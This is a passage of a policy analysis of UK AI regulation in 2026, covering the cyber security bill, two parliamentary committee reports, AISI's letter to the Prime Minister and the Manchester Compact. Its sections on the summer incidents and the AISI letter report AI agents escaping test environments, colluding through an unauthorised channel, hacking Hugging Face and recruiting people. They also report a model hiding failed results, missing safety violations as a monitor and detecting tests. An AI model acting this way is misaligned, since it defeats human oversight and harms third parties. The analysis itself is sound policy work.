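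It is also a poor fit for testing before release, because a model that nobody has bought is not yet supplying an essential service. If the developer were already a critical supplier because of an earlier model, ministers could argue that their power also covered its next one, and on Smith's broad reading they might succeed. A new company with a first model would not be covered until it had customers. AISI would then be testing a model that criminals could already use, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

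Within its own field, however, the clause could lead to penalties for developers that refuse to tell officials why their agents damaged a customer's systems, which they may do under the current voluntary system. That would be a real change in the relationship between the government and AI companies, and it went further than anything a minister had put before Parliament since the 2024 election.

### One week's notice

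Smith objected mainly to the procedure. The government tabled its clause at the last stage when peers normally make substantial changes, and she expected the following Monday, 26 October, to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. That gave peers one week to consider what she called the British state's first power to regulate AI.

The original bill had received far more attention than the AI clause. In February, the MPs on the committee could question expert witnesses about it and read the 40 submissions. Two Lords committees, one of which specialises in the powers that bills give to ministers, reported on it in July. All of this happened before the AI clause existed. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November the bill as a whole had been in development for more than five years.

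Smith underestimated the number of chances, since the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. But at that stage MPs deal only with the Lords' changes, usually in a few hours and without witnesses. They could vote against a clause or alter it, but they had little opportunity to ask an AI company or a water company how it would work.

The government could fairly reply that the alternative was to wait for another bill. Ministers had been promising an AI bill since 2024, and an AI agent could carry out a cyber attack before they produced one. Companies would also have a say when ministers consulted on the regulations, but this would be a limited safeguard because Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations as a whole.

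The government was also largely responsible for the timing. Peers proposed ways of covering AI companies in August, and Lloyd rejected the proposals at the beginning of September. If ministers had accepted the principle then, peers could have examined a draft in Grand Committee. The objection is therefore sound, but it is a stronger argument for keeping the regulations narrow and having Parliament review them after a year or two than for rejecting the clause.

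### Did the campaign cause the change?

The sequence of events makes campaigners look influential. They had argued for two years that AI companies should have legal duties. Sobel proposed his clause in June, peers proposed theirs in August, more than 70 parliamentarians signed the letter in September, and the government acted in October. ControlAI had promoted new clause 12 and publishes a copy of it, so it was clearly involved in at least one of these steps.

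The contents of the government's proposal suggest a smaller role for the campaign. Narayan's three examples were about reporting and learning from incidents, and were closest to Harding's clause on near misses and amendment 6 on sharing data with AISI. He did not mention a shutdown power, red lines or powers for AISI, which were the proposals nearest to the campaigners' main demands. Harding was chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, so she would have known why incident reports are useful without hearing it from an AI safety group.

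PauseAI UK may have had some influence on amendment 6, which referred to "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". In January PauseAI UK (2026) had warned the Commons committee about "autonomous and adaptive systems". The similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because the previous government had used the same two ideas to define AI in its 2023 white paper, and many people working on AI policy had adopted them.

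A simpler explanation for the timing is that events put pressure on the government. AI agents carried out cyber attacks in the summer of 2026, and the American request in September to withhold models from AISI then showed ministers how little the voluntary system guaranteed. Narayan's own explanation was "how fast AI capabilities are advancing". A minister would be unlikely to credit a pressure group anyway, but the explanation is plausible, and the government would have faced this pressure even if ControlAI had never existed.

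Ordinary bargaining with the Lords probably mattered as well. The October package also limited the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This partly addressed the complaint behind the fair-trial amendment, which the government had defeated in June and peers from four groups had since revived. Labour has no majority in the Lords, and a government facing votes it may lose often makes concessions shortly before the report stage. If that explains the limits on information sharing, it may also explain the concessions on AI.

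On this evidence, the attacks and the dispute with Washington did most to change ministers' minds. Campaigners and the peers who worked with them made it easier for ministers to act quickly, because they had spent months arguing about how a cyber security bill could cover AI. Without them, ministers might have responded with another voluntary agreement. The case that the campaign influenced ministers would be much stronger if a document showed that officials had worked from one of the peers' drafts.

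### The bill in early December

The bill was close to becoming law. After the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, it had to go back to the Lords, who were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. If peers accepted them all, only royal assent would remain. Otherwise, the bill would return to the Commons and keep passing between the two Houses until they agreed.

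After royal assent, ministers would still have to consult the industry and write the regulations before AI companies had new duties. That can take a long time, as it did with the Online Safety Act. In the meantime, AISI would keep asking developers for access.

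## Committee reports and the Burnham government's response

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI went beyond their instructions during testing and development, and some got into real computer systems. Two parliamentary committees then called for legal duties on AI developers. Andy Burnham's government responded with money, security guidance and a plan for an international agreement, and indicated that any British AI bill would have to come later.

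### The summer incidents

In the best-known incident, in July, several agents that OpenAI was testing got round the limits of the test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the case with Kanishka Narayan in a letter on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

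Three days later, Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) gave Parliament the government's account of the summer's incidents. In each, the operators set an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. One agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents co-ordinated for several days through a channel their operators had not intended, possibly the message board mentioned in Onwurah's letter. Some agents also tried to get real people to act for them.

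Narayan said less about AISI's own incident. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. When it detected the problem, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, which is roughly what an incident-reporting law would require of a company. It then began to restrict internet access, monitor its tests in real time and isolate agents more strictly. The incident was still embarrassing, because some campaigners want AISI to inspect how well companies contain their agents.

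Operators had made several of the incidents more likely. Some had weakened a model's safeguards to find out what it could do. Some had misconfigured the test environment or set a task that the agent could not complete as instructed. Others had told a model that it was in a simulation, and the model kept acting as if that were true after it reached the real internet.

Narayan concluded that existing security practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. This is reassuring because nobody has to invent a new safeguard first, but it is also a good argument for regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have as much expertise in this field as anyone, yet all three failed to take precautions that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends and that a law could at least require.

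Narayan also said in the statement that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. This is awkward for the government because the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mostly raises standards for organisations that might be attacked. Such standards were not enough in these cases, so the obvious place for an extra rule is the developer's test environment, where the agents started.

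Containment will also have to improve quickly. According to AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Over a year, that is an increase of:

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times

The newest models had substantially exceeded even this trend. Narayan accepted that security had to keep up. He cited £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to consider stronger protections in the NCSC's guidance or in a forthcoming statutory code. He did not answer Onwurah's question about whether voluntary commitments were enough.

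### The human rights committee's AI bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, published its report a week after Narayan's statement. It had begun its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. It concluded that the government should introduce a dedicated AI bill and set up a new regulator.

The committee worried most about people who may never learn that AI has affected them. It heard about software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and recognises faces in public places. A worker who does not know that software flagged her cannot challenge the result, and if she finds out, her employer may be unable to explain it. The committee also found that large developers could too easily pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, although those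 organisations are often less able to find faults.

Ministers had defended the existing rules at a February hearing, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. The main example he could think of was the legal conditions for automated decisions about people. He said most other regulators check compliance after release. Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need approval first. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet, and that AISI's work with developers before release, combined with enforcement afterwards, was "an appropriate starting position".

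Both comparisons fit some AI systems. Nobody needs a licence to sell a program that suggests birthday presents, but a model that can help a novice make a nerve agent has more in common with a dangerous drug. The committee's bill would therefore regulate systems according to risk. It would impose light duties on tools for shopping or planning social events, and require approval before anyone could supply or use a system that posed a high risk to human rights.

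Everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable care to prevent unacceptable risks, with duties that depended on their role and the seriousness of the danger. Organisations using AI in ways that significantly affect people would have to tell them so and explain it in terms they could understand. They could not avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee present in the process. The new regulator, separate from AISI, could punish companies that broke the rules. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee thought the EU's AI Act could be a useful starting point for the duty of care. Labour's manifesto had promised much narrower rules.

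The committee also wanted to ban some AI, such as systems that use subliminal techniques or infer people's emotions. It extended the ban to developing or supplying "very powerful AI systems", such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. This is close to what ControlAI wants. Neither the report's summary nor the Joint Committee on Human Rights' news release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), mentions the proposed ban on very powerful systems.

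As worded, the ban does not settle the hardest question, which is how a court or regulator would decide whether a system carried such a risk before it was built. Every developer would say that its own system did not. ControlAI's draft tries to provide a way to decide with its list of precursor skills. The committee left the precise list of prohibited practices to a public consultation.

Alex Sobel, who introduced ControlAI's bill that same month, chairs the committee. Another member, the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, had signed Sobel's new clause 12 in June. Their membership shows that the campaign had sympathisers on the committee, but it does not prove that the campaign shaped the report's conclusions. Sobel and Swayne hold two of its twelve seats, so they could not have carried the recommendation alone. Lord Alton, a crossbench peer, chaired both the February hearing and the September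 meeting at which ten members agreed the text.

That same week, ministers said a ban was not the right approach, after more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government replied formally to the committee on 20 November, six days after its two-month deadline. It stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Narayan had said much the same in February, before the summer's incidents.

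### The business committee's ten gaps

The second inquiry moved much faster. On 13 October MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished by hearing from AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November.

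The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made an economic case for regulation. It estimated, from OECD figures, that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output, but argued that businesses and the public would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. That is a sensible argument to put to a government that seems to have delayed its bill for the sake of growth. However, the £38 billion comes from the top of the OECD's range, and the gain at the bottom would be about £12 billion.

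The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and wanted the government to close all of them. Events since 2024 provide an example of each gap.

| Gap | What the committee wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk thresholds | Definitions of harms and acceptable risks | After the Seoul summit, each company set its own thresholds |
| II. Access | Legal powers to obtain models | A White House request cut AISI off from new models for 17 days |
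| III. Verification | Independent checks of companies' safety claims | Anthropic redacted much of an evaluator's evidence |
| IV. Internal use and training | Controls before release, including enforceable containment | Agents broke out of test environments |
| V. Evidence | Proof of safety before release | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its first safety report |
| VI. Incidents | Compulsory reporting | Onwurah had to ask ministers what companies must report |
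| VII. Power to stop | Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Regulators cannot block the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks |
| VIII. Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards | Chinese developers are publishing more open-weight models |
| IX. Liability | Better ways to obtain redress | Developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems |
| X. Whistleblowers | Stronger protection | Staff left OpenAI and Anthropic before testifying about safety |

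The fourth gap is the most important addition to the campaign's earlier demands. Peter Kyle's short bill was about testing models before the public could use them, and most outside proposals also focused on release. But all of the summer's incidents happened during testing or development. A law that took effect only a few weeks before a model's launch would have applied too late to cover them, and it would not cover a company that used its best model only for its own research.

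Containment rules would be fairly practical to write, because the NCSC already publishes advice on running AI agents securely, but harder to enforce against companies based abroad.

The fifth gap presents a different difficulty because, as with Baroness Kidron's red lines clause, nobody could prove that a powerful model was safe. A workable law would have to require good evidence about particular dangers. Somebody would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the first gap has to be closed before the fifth. The evidence would matter most for open-weight models, the subject of the eighth gap, because nobody can recall them after publication.

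Liability could cover some cases that inspectors would miss. A developer that knew it would have to compensate a company like Hugging Face for an attack by its agent would have a reason to pay for better monitoring, even without inspections. But compensation comes after the harm, and a small developer could not pay for a large disaster. Whistleblower protection might work sooner, because employees often know about a failed safety test before outsiders do, though a British law could protect staff in London much more easily than staff in San Francisco.

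To close the gaps, the committee proposed combining five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international co-operation with a convention on AI safety. The general duty is the most promising for a technology that changes quickly, because Parliament would not have to predict every danger, just as it did not list every unsafe machine when it required employers to protect their workers. But the duty is vague, and developers would not know exactly what it required until a regulator or court told them. Criminal penalties would deter some hackers but would not have stopped any of the summer's incidents, because nobody was misusing the agents.

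The committee acknowledged that no single approach would be enough, and asked ministers for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. A government looking for a reason to wait could spend a year on that strategy, and the short bill had already stalled once after ministers widened it. Ministers could avoid another delay by starting with compulsory reporting and legal access to models, which need less new theory than thresholds or liability.

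### What the two committees would regulate

The committees agreed that developers should have legal duties and that AISI's voluntary arrangements provided too few guarantees. They disagreed about which harms to prioritise.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Harm to people's rights from any AI system | Dangers from frontier AI |
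| Who would have duties | Everyone from developers to the organisations that use AI | Mainly developers |
| Before release | Approval for high-risk systems | Safety evidence and legal access to models |
| Criminal law or bans | Bans on some uses and on very powerful systems that risk serious harm | Penalties for misusing models |
| International law | The Council of Europe's AI convention | A new convention on AI safety |

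A worker flagged by her employer's software would benefit much more from the human rights committee's bill than from the business committee's proposals. The bill would entitle her to an explanation and give her a regulator to complain to. The business committee's proposals on redress and digital rights might help her, but most of the others concern models that her employer's software may not use.

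The business committee's approach better fits the case of an unreleased agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company. The human rights committee would also place duties on developers, including during design, but those duties concern risks to human rights. An attack on a company's servers does not obviously threaten human rights unless it exposes people's private data or endangers them.

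The two reports overlap most on the gravest dangers. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people threatens the right to life as well as national security, and both committees wanted powers to intervene before release. A frontier AI bill could cover this common ground and leave most of the rules on employers, landlords and police forces to another bill, although the human rights committee wanted all the rules in a single bill.

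The committees also differ on international law. The UK has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's convention, which commits countries to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In February, Swayne asked Narayan what was delaying ratification. Narayan saw no significant obstacle but said the work was extensive and it was still an open question how far the convention would apply to private companies. The business committee instead published a call for evidence on how Britain could secure a new convention in 2027.

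Neither committee can force ministers to act, but the reports make it harder to dismiss the campaign as the cause of a few outsiders. Labour members hold seven of the eleven seats on the business committee and half the seats on the human rights committee. One of the seven, Chris Bloore, had signed new clause 12, but as with Swayne, his membership alone does not explain the report.

### What ministers said in the autumn

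Ministers' language changed more than their policy. In February Narayan told the human rights committee that AI was not "some radically new magical thing". He also welcomed a shift in international discussion since Bletchley Park, away from "super long-term risk" and towards harms people were already experiencing. On 12 October he said at Imperial College London that the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

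In that speech, Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. He used this to argue that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison supports the campaigners' case more than his, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no right to enter an AI company or see its models.

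Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say what would make a law necessary. The next day, senior officials admitted to MPs that the government had still not decided how or when it would act, according to Liam Byrne in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announcement. Byrne is a critic of the delay, but his account fits that of Breese, who a few days earlier had described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

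Byrne had also written to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan replied, confirming that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times to explain the government's approach. An article is a poor substitute for a consultation, because companies and charities have no formal way to respond to it and officials do not have to publish an answer.

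The government proposed a power over AI companies in the cyber security bill later in October. The speech's other practical commitment was that AISI would help develop international technical standards, starting that afternoon with an initial view of where it wanted progress.

### AISI's letter

Pressure then came from inside government. On 29 November, AISI's directors warned Burnham in a letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). No 10 published the letter the next day.

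Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports figures from the two leading companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. At the extreme, AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. AISI said it was highly uncertain how far this would go. It was concerned that AI systems might take over more of the work while people became less able to monitor them.

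AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggests why. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI had it review records of AI behaviour, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. When AISI showed it the written reasoning behind the behaviour, it missed violations in 51%. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. This is a problem for any company that plans to use AI models to supervise other models because there is too much work for people to check.

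The model also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in normal use, and AISI would face this problem even if Parliament gave it the right to demand access to every model before release. Legal access would still be valuable, especially if it included a company's records of how the model behaved in ordinary work, but a good result in AISI's tests would not prove that the model was safe.

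### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham read parts of AISI's letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. He said he was starting "a new conversation about AI" and drawing a line in the sand. According to Byrne's transcript, he also said that conversations with the leading companies had helped prompt this, and that even some people in the AI world thought intervention was needed.

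Burnham proposed four principles for the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that he hopes the G20 will accept at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also be a force for good, which he took to include keeping models away from "bad actors". That aim is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

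Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. Six of the report's ten gaps have a rough counterpart in the principles: verification, containment, evidence before release, incident reporting, the power to stop a model and irreversible release. The principles leave out legal access to models, risk thresholds, liability and whistleblowers, and they lack the legal force the committee wanted. According to the press release published that afternoon, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. British ministers had been making similar requests and offers since Bletchley Park.

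The release contains no commitment to a frontier AI bill. Asked about one at the hearing, Burnham indicated that countries should agree common principles before Britain passed a further law, according to Business Quarter. He pointed to the cyber security bill as a way to add requirements but accepted that it did not fully deal with AI. The government has set no timetable for anything more.

There is a good case for working through the G20, because its members include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, and an agreement could influence companies that a British law would struggle to reach. But G20 declarations do not bind companies, so even if the compact succeeded, Britain would still need an Act to make developers report incidents or admit independent experts. Waiting for the summit would therefore save little work, and ministers could consult on a draft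 Act while they negotiated.

Waiting would also use up much of the time left in this Parliament, which has to dissolve by July 2029, about 20 months after the Manchester summit. Labour has already spent more than two years in office without publishing a consultation on the bill. Burnham said that the speed of AI development might force governments to introduce safeguards before the summit. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubted that even the existing timetable would hold, based on Burnham's first four months in office.

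At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee could settle disputes between the Cabinet Office and the business department, including over which of them should write a bill, but its job is to promote AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers. The Budget had also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. No 10 did not say how much of this AISI would get. More money would help AISI hire testers and buy computing power, but companies could still refuse to give it their models.

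The other measures followed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. He also promised an amendment to the cyber security bill that would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. On 2 December, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disabled their first.

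On the day between, ten civil society organisations had asked Burnham for an AI law based on human rights, much as the human rights committee had in September. His next deadline was in December, as AISI was due to publish its proposed standards before G20 members met in Miami on the 14th and 15th.
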